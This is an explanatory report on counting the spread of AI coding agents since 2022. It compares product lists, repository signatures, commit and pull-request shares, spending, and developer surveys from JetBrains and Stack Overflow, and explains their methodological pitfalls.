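# How the spread of AI coding agents since 2022 has been counted

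## What a coding agent is and what can be counted

A coding agent is a program that takes a software task in plain language, such as a request to fix a bug, and carries it out by reading, editing and running code. It is built around a large language model, the kind of AI system that also powers chatbots. Hardly any coding agents existed in 2022. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes them as promising academic work in 2024 and as an established category of tools only in 2025. GitHub is the most common website for sharing and developing software. In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of new proposals to change code there, according to GitHub's yearly figures, as reported by EconoTimes in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

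The rise between those two dates was steep, but its shape depends on what one counts. "The number of coding agents" can mean at least five things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how agents work and how programmers store their code.

### Completion, chat and agents

Code completion came first. GitHub's Copilot, which started in 2021, runs inside a developer's code editor and suggests the next line or block as the developer types. The developer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or keeps typing. Completing code is close to what a language model does anyway, which is to continue a text. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of a prompt that describes a function for downloading files and stops after the first line of its code, leaving the model to continue.

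With chat assistance, the developer describes a problem and the model replies with code. The developer copies the code into the project, runs it, and returns with the error message if it fails. The model is still doing completion. It keeps no memory between requests, so the chat software resends the whole conversation each time and the model writes the next reply.

A coding agent copies code into files and runs it, as well as writing it. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. A tool is a function that the surrounding program, which developers call the harness, makes available to the model, such as reading a file, changing a line or running a command. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a request in a fixed format. The harness detects the request,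 carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.

Product names blur these differences. "Codex" was the name of the model behind the first Copilot, and OpenAI now uses it for its coding agent. "Copilot" covers both completion in the editor and an agent that makes whole changes by itself, so a developer who reports using Copilot may mean either.

### The loop on one small task

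Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, uses the task "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" as a worked example in its documentation. The file auth.ts contains code, and tests are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. The harness sends the task to the model with a list of the available tools.

In the first round, the model requests the command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second round, the model requests the contents of two files, the code and its tests. In the third, it requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of the tests, and the three that failed now pass. In the fourth, it writes a one-sentence report that the bug is fixed and requests no tool. Because there is no tool request, the harness ends the loop and gives the developer the report, the cost of the run and the number of tokens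 used (tokens are the short pieces of text in which models read and write).

Some developers set the harness to require their approval before every edit or command. Others let it approve everything automatically, and they come back when the work is done.

According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a run of this kind ends when the model judges the task complete or needs more information. A count of finished tasks based on completed runs would therefore include fixes that fail and runs that ended with a question to the user. Passing tests are decent evidence that a fix works, but many tasks have no tests, and nobody outside the loop has checked the result when the run ends.

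Counting rounds is no better, because companies define the unit differently. Anthropic counts the example above as four turns. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses "turn" for everything between the developer's request and the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls, so by that definition the same repair is one turn.

### How the work enters a project's history

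At this point the repaired file exists only on the developer's computer. For anyone else to see it, it has to go into the project's repository, which is like a folder that stores the project's files along with the revision history of each one. The program Git keeps that history, and GitHub is a website that hosts repositories.

The developer records the repair by making a commit, either by hand or by telling the agent to do it. A commit is one saved set of changes, with a unique ID, a time, an author and usually a short message about what changed.

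Teams usually keep unfinished work apart from the main version of the project by putting their commits on a branch, which is a parallel version. A pull request proposes to bring the branch's changes into the main version. Colleagues read the changes, comment on particular lines, and accept or reject them. GitHub's *About pull requests* recommends the practice as a way to catch bugs before they reach the main branch. If the colleagues accept the changes, they merge the branch, and the repair to auth.ts becomes part of the project.

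The amount of work in a commit or pull request varies. Developers can save the same repair as one commit or as five, and Git's squash command combines several commits into one. Robbes and colleagues cite examples including a bug fix with Claude Code that changed two files and a new feature by Copilot that changed sixteen, each of which counts as one commit.

Outside researchers can count commits only in public repositories and have to guess about the rest. Open-source software, which anyone may use, modify and share, is normally kept in public repositories. Most companies keep their own code in private repositories, which are visible only to the owner and the collaborators the owner chooses.

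### Why agents leave a record at all

Once a developer accepts a completion, it looks the same as typed code in the file, and the commit carries the developer's name. Robbes and colleagues call it "essentially impossible" to tell afterwards whether a completion tool helped. For this reason, few early studies of Copilot used data from repositories, and most relied on experiments, observation and surveys.

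An agent that makes its own commits usually signs them. A commit message from Claude Code ends with a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5", an example given by the website VelvetShark. Anthropic explains in *How Claude Code works* that the line comes from instructions the harness adds to the conversation. Agents can also leave other traces, such as settings files or recognizable branch names. Anyone can search public repositories for these marks, and much of what outsiders know about the spread of agents comes from such searches.

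The signature is only a default, though. A Claude Code user can remove it by changing one setting, and the agent's commits then look like any others. Counting signatures can also overstate the use of agents. Microsoft's editor VS Code has a setting that names Copilot as co-author of a commit, and according to It's FOSS, the company changed the default from off to the broadest option without a release note. That option signed every commit in which AI had played any part, including inline completions, so a Copilot signature did not prove that an agent had been used.

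### One company, several answers

Take an imaginary company with ten developers and eight repositories, which began to use coding agents in January. At the end of March someone asks how many coding agents it has. (All the company's numbers are invented.)

One answer is three, because the developers use three different products. Across the whole market, counting products measures what is available. An agent that nobody uses counts as much as one that does nearly all the work. The total also depends on what counts as a separate product. OpenAI's Codex, for example, comes as a command-line program, a cloud service and an editor extension, so it could be counted as one product or three.

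The company pays for ten seats, or user licences. Six developers started an agent at least once in March, and two did so every working day. None of these counts of people gives the number of agents running, because one person can run several sessions at once in separate copies of a project. One of the two daily users usually has four running.

Researchers call a project an adopter if they find at least one trace of an agent in it. Four of the company's eight projects have one, so its project adoption rate is 50%. But in one of the four, the only trace is an instruction file for an agent that somebody tried in January and dropped. The other daily user, who has switched signatures off, works with an agent in a fifth project that shows no trace. These two errors cancel out, so four happens to be the right number of projects with agent work in March. An outsider would calculate a rate of 100%,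 because only two of the eight repositories are public and both contain traces.

Commits and pull requests measure the work itself. The company recorded 400 commits in March. Agents wrote 150 of them, or 37.5%, but 60 of those are unsigned, so a search for signatures finds only 90, or 22.5% of all commits. The visible share, the fraction of all agent work that a method can detect, is 90 out of 150, or 60%. Agents opened 20 of the month's 80 pull requests, or 25%, which is lower than their actual share of commits because several developers let the agent make commits but prefer to write the pull request themselves.

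Money is the last of the five. The company spent $2,000 on agents in March, $200 of it on seats and $1,800 on usage, and the developer with four sessions accounts for $1,500. Usage charges depend on the number of tokens. They add up in long sessions because the harness sends the growing conversation back to the model at every round. Willison notes, however, that providers usually charge less for the repeated part. For a small repair, Anthropic's sample program for fixing failing tests prints a cost of $0.0312. Spending shows heavy use better than a count of people does, but it also changes with prices. If the provider halved its rates in April, the bill would drop even if the developers worked as before.

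In the same month, the company had three agents, six people using them, four projects with traces, 150 commits and a bill of $2,000. Each figure is a correct measure of its agent use, but they don't necessarily change together. If the two daily users doubled their use in April, commits and spending would jump while the numbers of products, people and projects stayed the same.

### Stock and flow

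Any of these quantities can also appear in two forms. A flow is the amount in one period, such as a week or a month. A stock is the total that has built up to date. For the company's agent commits, the two look like this:

| Month | Agent commits in the month (flow) | Total since January (stock) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 20 |
| February | 60 | 80 |
| March | 150 | 230 |
| April | 150 | 380 |
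| May | 100 | 480 |

In April the agents made no more commits than in March, yet their all-time total grew by 65%. In May they made a third fewer, and the total still rose by 26%. An all-time total can only go up, so a rising curve is weak evidence that use is still growing. The monthly count is a better measure of growth, though it is less steady, since one holiday or one large clean-up job can move it.

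Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a public tracker of pull requests that bear an agent's mark, shows weekly counts and all-time totals side by side. In late October 2026, its weekly count for Claude Code was falling while the all-time total kept rising.

The difference is easier to miss when counting people and projects. Some survey questions measure a stock, such as whether someone has ever used an agent, and others measure use within a period, such as this month. A count of projects with traces is normally a stock, unless the researcher checks the date of each trace. The instruction file left over from January will still put its project on the list of adopters in May, and will keep it there until someone deletes the file.

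## How many coding agent products there are

Lists published in 2025 and 2026 include between 18 and 120 coding agent products. The market grew fast in those two years, but much of the variation is because the lists use different definitions of a coding agent and different rules for when two agents count as one product.

### Launches from 2022 to 2026

GitHub opened Copilot, then a code completion tool, to all developers on June 21, 2022, at $10 a month or $100 a year, according to Promptshelf's *AI Coding Tool Timeline*.

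In 2023 programmers began to run language models in loops. AutoGPT, the best known of these open-source experiments, had a model split a goal into steps and prompted it again after each step. Whether these were the first agents depends on the definition. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of AI agents of every kind, classes AutoGPT as a framework for building agents and leaves it out, but includes some systems from early 2023. Robbes and colleagues, who look only at coding, date the first agents to 2024.

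Cognition introduced its coding agent, Devin, in 2024. DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* credits Devin with raising the best score on SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in GitHub projects, from 1.96% to 13.86%. An agent that solved only one task in seven was hard to sell as a daily tool. By 2025 the better agents were solving more than 80% of the same tasks. Of the 67 systems in the 2024 catalogue, 18 came from academic labs.

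The large companies released their coding agents in 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) dates the first version of Anthropic's Claude Code to February 24 and its general release to May 22. That same week, GitHub announced a Copilot agent (May 19) and Google released Jules in public beta (May 20), according to the website longform.social. OpenAI also launched its Codex agent in May, and Google added a second product, Antigravity, in November. Robbes and colleagues put the total at a dozen agents in early 2025 and three dozen late in the year.

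Many of the 2026 launches were new forms of existing agents. OpenAI released a Codex app for directing several agents at once on February 2. Cognition announced Devin 2.2, Devin CLI (a command-line version) and Devin Security Swarm, all on July 28, according to Keenable's *47 major coding releases in eight months* (2026). New names also appeared. By October, Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) had profiles of Meta's Muse Code and Mistral's Vibe Code, and an agent called Pi reached version 1.0 on October 1.

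Exits are harder to date than launches because companies have much less reason to announce the end of a product than its launch. For example, Anaconda bought the maker of Kilo Code in July 2026, but the agent continued under its old name.

### What gets a product onto a list

The longest list by academic researchers comes from Robbes and colleagues and had 63 agents by February 2026. They included any tool that uses a language model to automate coding, as long as they could find its traces in repositories. This broad definition suited their goal of finding every project that uses an agent, since leaving out a popular tool would have missed projects, while including a marginal one did little harm. However, the list excludes any agent that leaves no traces, no matter how many people use it.

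Amplifying's index includes agents that leave no public signal it can count, and marks them as uncountable. In the June 2026 version of Amplifying's *Methodology*, the index tracked 34 agents, of which 22 were countable. The other 12 included Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. In August the index had 35 agents, still with 22 countable, and in November the counter above Amplifying's ranking showed "40 / 47". A quoted "number of agents in the Amplifying index" from that half-year could therefore be 22, 34 or 47, depending on the month and whether it includes uncountable agents.

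The website AGENTS.md promotes a common format for guidance files, the text files that instruct agents in a project. Robbes and colleagues noted that it listed 19 tools on November 14, 2025. A tool qualifies by supporting the format, which is easy to check, but the count reflects cooperation between companies more than the size of the market. It can also miss Claude Code, the agent with the most visible output, because Claude Code has its own guidance file, CLAUDE.md.

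The AI Agent Index has the most carefully written inclusion rules but is the least suitable for counting coding agents. For the 2024 edition, Casper and colleagues required a system to plan and act towards a goal without exact instructions. They left out tools that only propose fixes for requests on GitHub, since those cannot do a wide range of tasks. They also counted all versions of a system as one entry. The edition listed 67 systems, 50 of them in software engineering or computer use (operating a computer through its screen).

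For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30. An agent now had to be important by at least one of several measures, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It also had to be useful beyond one field. GitHub Copilot failed this second test because it is only for coding, while Claude Code passed because it can do general office and research tasks by writing code. Plotted on one chart, the two editions would show the number of agents falling from 67 to 30 in the year when the large companies entered the market.

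The least strict counts come from lists that software compiles from web pages. One such service, Keenable, found 18 "major" coding agents and tools for January to August 2026, including significant updates. Its other list, *120 coding agents and harnesses surfaced in one year* (2026), covers September 2025 to early September 2026 and has 109 entries dated 2026, which span almost the same eight months. The longer list includes previews, beta versions and frameworks, and does not require a release to be major. Keenable does not verify its lists, so neither number deserves much weight, but the gap between them illustrates how much a count can change when it is limited to "major" releases.

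### Charts of launches by year

Both editions of the AI Agent Index include a chart of releases over time. Casper and colleagues plotted when each of their 67 systems was first in use, and about half of the dates fall in the second half of 2024. They collected the systems between August 2024 and January 2025 and accepted only those available in 2024. Agents that appeared in 2023 but were no longer available in 2024 are therefore missing, so the chart understates early releases and makes the rise look steeper than it was.

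The chart by Staufer and colleagues dates each of their 30 products by its first release and shows a surge in late 2024 and 2025. It counts ChatGPT and Perplexity as agents from 2022, although they only gained the abilities of an agent later. The importance test also makes recent launches by small companies less likely to be included, because they have had little time to attract 10,000 searches.

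Neither chart separates coding agents from the rest. The running tally by Robbes and colleagues comes closest to tracking coding agents alone over time. It puts the first in 2024, a dozen in early 2025, three dozen in late 2025 and 63 in February 2026. The number has surely grown, but the last jump is probably too steep. Robbes and colleagues built their list by reading documentation and searching repositories, so the total also rose when they discovered an old tool.

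### One year under several rules

How much the rule matters is easiest to see with the date held fixed. On October 20, 2025, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for the traces of each agent they knew and published a table of the tools with more than 1,000 matches. A match is one file, commit, branch or pull request label that fits a tool's pattern. Applying different rules to that table gives these totals:

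| Rule | Tools in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 matches | 33 |
| The same, without a chatbot, three review tools and two planning aids | 27 |
| More than 1,000 matches, and a known signature in commits | 25 |
| More than 10,000 matches | 19 |
| More than 100,000 matches | 4 |

The six tools removed in the second row are ChatGPT; CodeRabbit, DeepSource and Sourcery, which mainly review code; and SpecKit and Taskmaster, which organize work for other agents. Each of these removals is debatable. The four tools in the last row are Codex, Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor. This selection is less debatable because the next tool down, Aider, had about 86,000 matches, compared with Cursor's 572,000.

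### When two agents are one product

A timeline that confused OpenAI's Codex agent with the 2021 model of the same name would date the agent four years too early.

Copilot and Cursor are harder to date because they changed. Both began as aids inside a code editor, and Robbes and colleagues date their agent-like functions to 2025. Dating each product from its first release puts Copilot at the very beginning of the history of agents, while dating it from the first release that could carry out a task puts Copilot among the many products of 2025. The second method is better for studying the spread of agents, but someone has to decide when a product became an agent, and companies add such functions gradually.

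The lists are longer because they include forks, which are copies of open-source programs that separate teams develop further. Roo Code began as a fork of Cline, Kilo Code as a fork of Roo Code, and Alibaba's Qwen Code as a fork of Google's Gemini CLI. Amplifying's November ranking lists all five separately among its 30 agents with counted output, so treating each family as one product would cut the total to 27. Counting forks separately seems reasonable to me as a measure of how many agents developers can choose from, but less so as a measure of how many agents people have invented.

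Renaming has a similar effect. In August 2026, Amplifying had a single row for "Gemini CLI / Antigravity CLI". By November it listed Gemini CLI and Antigravity separately, and its total had gone up by one, although Google had launched Antigravity a year earlier.

The total number of coding agents counted rarely falls when products close. Amplifying ranks agents by their total output to date, so an abandoned agent stays in the ranking. Roo Code has 22,508 units of output in the November ranking, but a search for its signed commits from late May to early October found only ten usable ones. GitHub flagged the search results as incomplete, so they suggest a decline but don't prove it.

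A sudden drop in output doesn't prove that a product has closed, either. In the latest week of Amplifying's late October data, Jules opened 23,134 pull requests and Copilot's agent opened 12,025. Four weeks later, the figures were 9 and 170. Both products may have been withdrawn, but it is also possible that their bots were renamed or that the search was faulty. A measurement problem is more likely, because the figures for two agents from different companies fell sharply in the same month.

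Some counts also include bots with a narrow job. CodeRabbit mainly reviews other people's pull requests, but Robbes and colleagues included it because it also commits small fixes. It accounts for less than 2% of the commits they detected. Amplifying examined 6,544 pull requests that CodeRabbit had opened and found that about a quarter recorded a request in chat to change the code, which is ordinary work for a coding agent. The case for counting Vercel Agent as a coding agent is weaker. Vercel is a web hosting company, and 498 of the agent's 500 sampled pull requests had titles about installing Vercel's own analytics tools. It still ranks 16th of 30, ahead of Cline and Amazon's Kiro.

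### A few products do nearly all the visible work

These disputes are almost all about small products. In the December 2026 edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*, Claude Code accounts for 83% of the visible output of 22 agents, measured in signed commits and pull requests. Claude Code, Cursor and Replit Agent together account for 94%, and the 16 smallest agents together account for 1%. In the August edition, the figures were 77% for Claude Code and 91% for the top three, so the market became more concentrated while the list of products grew.

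Economists can express a market's concentration as the number of equal-sized products that would produce it. They square each product's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the sum. If 22 agents had equal shares, the result would be 22. With the December shares of the visible market, it is about 1.4.

These shares are based on different units. Replit Agent, for instance, saves a commit after every prompt, while Amplifying counts Codex in pull requests. Counting only pull requests gives a similar result. In the week of November 23, Claude Code accounted for about 82% of pull requests from the six agents that Amplifying charts weekly. A more serious problem is that Claude Code signs its work by default and some rivals do not, so these figures probably overstate its share of all agent work.

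Use was already concentrated in October 2025, when Robbes and colleagues estimated that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot together had more than 80% of adoption. They expected a few agents to capture most use and the number of agents to shrink in the long run, as happened with earlier kinds of programming tools. Most use has so far stayed with a few agents, but the number of agents on the lists has not shrunk.

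The lists keep growing partly because a new agent is fairly cheap to make. The company needs a harness, but it can rent the model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that seven had published the code of their harness or framework for others to build on. A launch therefore shows that somebody expected demand, but not that developers switched to the product or that more of them now use agents.

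Some products are on the list because of very few users. Of 100 Muse Code commits that Amplifying sampled in October 2026, 83 came from one repository. For the agent Factory Droid, 71 of 81 sampled pull requests came from repositories with the same owner. The ten lowest agents in the November ranking, a third of the products, produced about 84,000 of 217.7 million units, or 0.04% of the visible output.

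A ranking by output can also leave out products that have many downloads or substantial revenue. Developers and their automated systems downloaded Pi 4.5 million times a week, more than any other agent in the same index except Codex and Claude Code, yet Pi is missing from the ranking. Windsurf brings in $82 million, according to Amplifying, but has no output that can be counted.

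## What developers say in surveys

Surveys can count users of agents that leave no public trace, such as Windsurf, because developers report their own use. They also cover work in private company repositories. JetBrains, which makes code editors, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, both run large yearly surveys. For 2026, JetBrains reported that 39% of professional developers used Claude Code at work, while Stack Overflow's figure for Claude Code was 66%. Most of this gap probably exists because the two percentages describe different groups of people.

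### How a developer survey is made

Nobody has a list of the world's developers from which to draw a random sample, so survey companies recruit respondents through advertisements, websites and mailing lists. For its *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025), JetBrains used ads on Google, X, Facebook and Instagram, Chinese sites such as Zhihu, and its own channels, and asked respondents to send the link to their peers. To keep a few countries from dominating the sample, it collected at least 300 responses from outside its own channels in each of 19 regions.

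The questionnaire had 585 questions, but each person saw only some of them, depending on their earlier answers and on chance. Respondents took 30 minutes on average. JetBrains then removed suspicious responses using 34 criteria. For example, it excluded people who finished too fast and people who said they were 18 to 20 but had more than 16 years of professional experience. That left 24,534 people.

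Even a clean sample can have too many people from one country or too many customers of the company that runs the survey. Companies correct for this by giving each respondent a weight, so that someone with a weight of 0.5 counts as half a person. JetBrains used raking, a common way to calculate these weights, for a January 2026 survey about AI tools.

### Raking with 100 developers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company that makes a code editor surveys 100 developers in Europe and Asia. Sixty live in Europe, and sixty use the company's editor. The company knows from other sources that only 40% of developers live in Europe and only 30% use its editor. It doesn't know what share of all European developers use the editor, so it can't directly adjust each of the four groups in the table below to its correct size.

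Raking corrects one characteristic at a time. The company first multiplies each European's weight by 40/60 and each Asian's by 60/40. The regional shares are now right, but editor users still make up 56.7% of the weighted sample. The company then multiplies their weights by 30/56.7 and everyone else's by 70/43.3. This corrects the share of editor users but lowers the European share to 35.6%, so the company adjusts for region again, then for the editor, and continues until both shares are right.

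| Group | Respondents | After first region step | After first editor step | Final weighted size | Respondents who use agent X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, editor users | 40 | 26.7 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 10 |
| Europe, others | 20 | 13.3 | 21.5 | 24.5 | 10 |
| Asia, editor users | 20 | 30.0 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 8 |
| Asia, others | 20 | 30.0 | 48.5 | 45.5 | 14 |

Without weights, 42% of the sample uses agent X. With the final weights, the share is 54%, because the agent is most popular in the last group, which was much too small in the sample.

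The correction makes the result less precise. Each person in the last group counts as almost 2.3 people, so one unusual respondent there can move the result by more than two percentage points. By a standard formula, the 100 weighted responses are about as informative as 67 unweighted ones. To weight its yearly survey, JetBrains solves a system of more than 30 equations and inequalities covering things like employment and programming languages, and chooses the solution in which the weights vary least.

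Raking corrects only for the characteristics it uses. If Asian developers who like AI are more willing to take surveys than those who don't, then 14 out of 20 is too high, and giving that group more weight makes the error worse. The population totals treated as known can also be wrong. In 2025, JetBrains set the share of students and unemployed people at 17% in every country because it had no other estimate. It took the targets for its January 2026 survey from the 2025 survey, so any errors in the older data carried over.

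### The JetBrains series

JetBrains asks which tools people use at work and gives the results as shares of all professional developers, including those who use no AI. Its definition of developers includes anyone who codes in jobs such as architect, data scientist or tester, though about 90% of the sample are developers or programmers in the ordinary sense. The figures below come from JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) and *AI Coding Agents* (2026).

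| Used at work | April–June 2025 | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 3% | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | not reported | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | not reported | 18% | 12% |
| JetBrains' own AI tools | not reported | 11% | 9% |
| Sample | 24,534 developers | over 10,000 professionals | over 15,000 professionals |

JetBrains says the January figure for Claude Code was 1.5 times the figure from a September 2025 survey, which would put the September figure at about 12%.

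The increase for Claude Code is far too large to be due to chance. In a random sample of 15,000 people, a result of 39% would have a margin of error of less than one point. The three columns come from two kinds of survey, which is a bigger concern than sampling error. The first and last are from the long yearly survey, while January's is from a shorter one called AI Pulse, which JetBrains promoted through Instagram ads and, in China, through Zhihu. Some of the change between January and summer could come from reaching different people. This matters most for small changes and single countries. For example, Cursor's share in China fell from 28% to 16% in about half a year, and it is hard to know how much of that fall is real.

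Awareness of the tools also rose, which supports the view that the large increases are real. The share of developers who had heard of Claude Code rose from 31% in spring 2025 to 49% in September and 57% in January 2026. For Codex, it rose from 27% that month to 65% by summer, after OpenAI launched the Codex desktop app.

JetBrains published the full report of its 2026 survey on November 27. According to DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a short Chinese news item, the report is based on 28,945 valid responses, and 96% of working developers used at least one AI tool at work. DoNews labels the item as AI-generated, so its details need some caution. The figures for Claude Code and Copilot are again 39% and 21%, but they probably come from the same answers as the summer figures and so aren't independent confirmation.

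### The same 90% with two meanings

In January 2026, JetBrains reported that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work, including those who only asked a chatbot about code. It also reported that 74% used specialized tools, such as coding assistants, AI editors and agents. In the summer, JetBrains reported that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at least once a week and 68% used them daily.

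A chart that joined the two 90% figures would show no growth over six months in which Claude Code's share doubled. The series for use of any AI tool at work starts with the 85% in JetBrains' *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (2025) and continues with the 96% from November. It has little room left to rise, and it can't show developers moving from chatbots to agents.

The 90% figure for agents is also loose, as it covers agents "in one form or another". JetBrains' summer figures for the seven products it describes add up to only 110%. If 90% of developers really used an agent every week, either few of them used more than one of these products or many used others.

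### A survey by a company that sells agents

JetBrains has its own coding agent, Junie, and builds Claude, Codex and other agents into its editors, so it took several steps to keep its interests out of the results. In January it left AI out of the survey's ads and description to avoid attracting enthusiasts or skeptics, and it kept its own name off the ads and starting page. JetBrains' research panel supplied about 16% of responses. The company weighted responses partly by how familiar respondents were with its products. In 2025 it reduced the share of JetBrains users by a further 10%, because they may be more willing to complete its surveys, but it still considered some bias likely.

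The results don't look tilted towards JetBrains' own tools, whose share fell slightly while Claude Code's and Codex's rose. But the company benefits if readers believe that agents in general have become standard, and weighting by brand doesn't correct for that. Stack Overflow isn't neutral either, since it sells companies data for AI systems.

### The Stack Overflow series

Stack Overflow first asked about AI tools in 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used them that year, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The question, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?", covers everything from chatbots to agents, so it mostly tracks the spread of AI help of any kind.

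Respondents choose to take part, mainly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's website, blog or mailing list. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), a chart based on the survey, warns that they are not a random sample. Between 26,004 and 67,237 professional developers have answered the AI question each year, according to Our World in Data, with the lowest number in 2025. A shrinking sample doesn't create bias by itself, but the survey would miss more and more heavy AI users if the developers who stopped visiting the website are the ones who now ask an AI instead.

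The 2026 survey results can't be compared directly with those from the previous three surveys. In 2026 Stack Overflow added agents to the question, asked about people's role at work instead of their development process, and had respondents tick the kinds of tools they use. It also stopped asking whether people were developers by profession, so Our World in Data instead uses responses from people who write code as a primary part of their job. This is a reasonable replacement, but a difference between the 2025 and 2026 results could come from the new question, the new group or a change in behavior.

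Stack Overflow first asked about agents in its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), which defined them as "autonomous software entities that can operate with minimal to no direct human intervention". Of the 31,877 people who answered, 31% said they used agents at work and 14% said they did so daily. The question covered work of any kind, "development or otherwise", so an agent that sorts email would count. But a developer who approves every edit might have decided that the definition didn't fit.

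Stack Overflow asked again in late April 2026, in a short survey of 1,100 people. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that agent use had risen to 59% and daily use to 37%. The "yes" options were the same in both years, and the increase is about ten times the margin of error for a random sample of that size.

However, this survey was specifically about agents. State of Web Dev AI, a 2026 survey of 7,258 developers, warns that AI-focused surveys probably attract people who already use AI (quoted in beSpacific, *State of Web Dev AI survey*, 2026). The same bias may have made 59% too high here, though the direction is hardly in doubt.

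The figures for "no" answers are less reliable because Stack Overflow's comparison chart appears to have two labels the wrong way round. The chart shows the share of people who use AI but not agents falling from 37% to 16%, and the share who use no AI rising from 14% to 21%. In the original 2025 results, however, the 14% were people who used AI only for completion, and the roughly 37% were people who had no plans to use agents. With the 2025 labels restored, the chart shows no sign that developers were giving up AI.

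### Whom the 2026 percentages describe

The main 2026 survey was open for seven weeks and received 30,903 responses, according to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Far fewer people answered the AI questions, and some of the best-known results cover only some of those people. The table also includes figures from Stack Overflow's blog post *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which doesn't give the number of respondents behind each percentage.

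| 2026 result | Share of which group |
|---|---|
| 62% view AI tools favorably | 14,428 people who answered |
| 87% trust AI output to some degree | 14,304 people who answered |
| 73% use coding assistants or agents daily | people who use coding assistants or agents |
| 66% use coding agents | people who use AI |
| 66% use Claude Code, 59% use Copilot | probably people who use coding agents |

The last row is an inference. The post calls Claude Code and Copilot the "agents of choice" right after it gives the share of AI users who use coding agents. The 2025 survey also supports this reading, because Stack Overflow asked its product question only of people who said they used or developed agents. Of the 8,323 who answered, 41% had used Claude Code and 68% had used Copilot.

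These 8,323 people were 17% of everyone who took the 2025 survey. The 41% for Claude Code was about 3,400 people, or 7% of all respondents. For Copilot, the same calculation gives 12%, well below JetBrains' 29% for that year. Many developers used Copilot only for completion, and they would have seen the question only if they also used or developed agents.

Copilot's share of agent users fell from 68% to 59%, but its number of users may still have grown, because the total number of agent users rose a lot between the two surveys.

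The survey's overview page reports that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, but that figure may cover only daily users. In the blog post, a third of "daily users" use AI for four hours or more, which closely matches the 31% in its chart of hours. If the whole chart covers only daily users, the share of all respondents who used AI for at least an hour a day is lower than 80%.

### People who skipped the AI questions

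In the 2026 survey, 47% of respondents answered the question about their attitude to AI, down from 68% in 2025. Some of this drop has nothing to do with AI, because the questionnaire was long and many people left questions blank. Even the question about company size got only 21,115 answers, but the one about attitudes to AI got about a third fewer.

The effect depends on the views of the respondents who did not answer. If half of them view AI favorably, the figure for all 30,903 respondents is 56%, not the published 62%. At the extremes, it would be 29% if none of them do and 82% if all of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but the published figure could plausibly be off by several points. The overview page gives the number of answers next to each percentage, which at least lets readers check this.

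### How trust rose from 31% to 87%

Stack Overflow says the share of people with some trust in AI output rose from 31% to 87% in a year. The 2025 report gives 33%, not 31%, but the answer options also changed completely, which is a larger problem for the comparison.

In 2025, people rated how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output. About 3% highly trusted it and 30% somewhat trusted it, while 46% distrusted it somewhat or highly. The rest presumably chose the neutral option, which Stack Overflow had added that year. In 2026, the options described situations in which people might trust AI:

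- 48% trust it when they can easily verify the output.
- 16% trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions.
- 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks.
- 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.
- 12% do not trust it for most work tasks.

The 87% is the sum of the first four. A developer who checks every line because AI often gets things wrong could honestly have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify" in 2026 without changing their mind. Counting only the people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23% for 2026, which is lower than in 2025. That comparison isn't valid either, but it shows how much the result depends on which answers count as trust.

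The question about attitudes is a better guide than the one about trust because its answer options changed much less. The favorable share rose from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, and the unfavorable share rose from 20% to 22%. If trust had nearly tripled, attitudes would probably have changed more.

### Why the two surveys disagree about the same product

For Claude Code, the different bases can explain most of the gap. If 66% of AI users use coding agents, and 66% of those agent users use Claude Code, then about 44% of AI users use it. Including people who don't use AI would lower the figure a little more, bringing it close to JetBrains' 39%.

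The same calculation for Copilot gives 39%, still almost twice JetBrains' 21%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the questions' wording. JetBrains asks about current use at work, while Stack Overflow asked in 2025 whether people had used each product, without specifying when. If the 2026 question was similar, someone who had switched from Copilot to Claude Code would tick both. This would inflate the numbers for a declining product more than for a new one.

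Where respondents live may also affect the results. JetBrains weights its results to match the world's developers by region. Awareness of Copilot is higher in Europe, the UK and the US (86% to 90%) than worldwide (79%), so a survey with too many people from those places would probably overstate its use. Use also varies with company size. In January 2026, 40% of developers in companies with more than 5,000 employees used Copilot, compared with 29% overall.

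The surveys agree much more on the products' ranking, because each compares them among the same group of respondents. JetBrains found Copilot ahead of Claude Code in January 2026 and Claude Code far ahead by summer. In April, 61% of Stack Overflow's respondents used Copilot and 51% used Claude Code, but in its main 2026 survey Claude Code led by 66% to 59%. Both companies found that Claude Code overtook Copilot during 2026, although they recruited respondents in different ways.

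### What other surveys ask about agents

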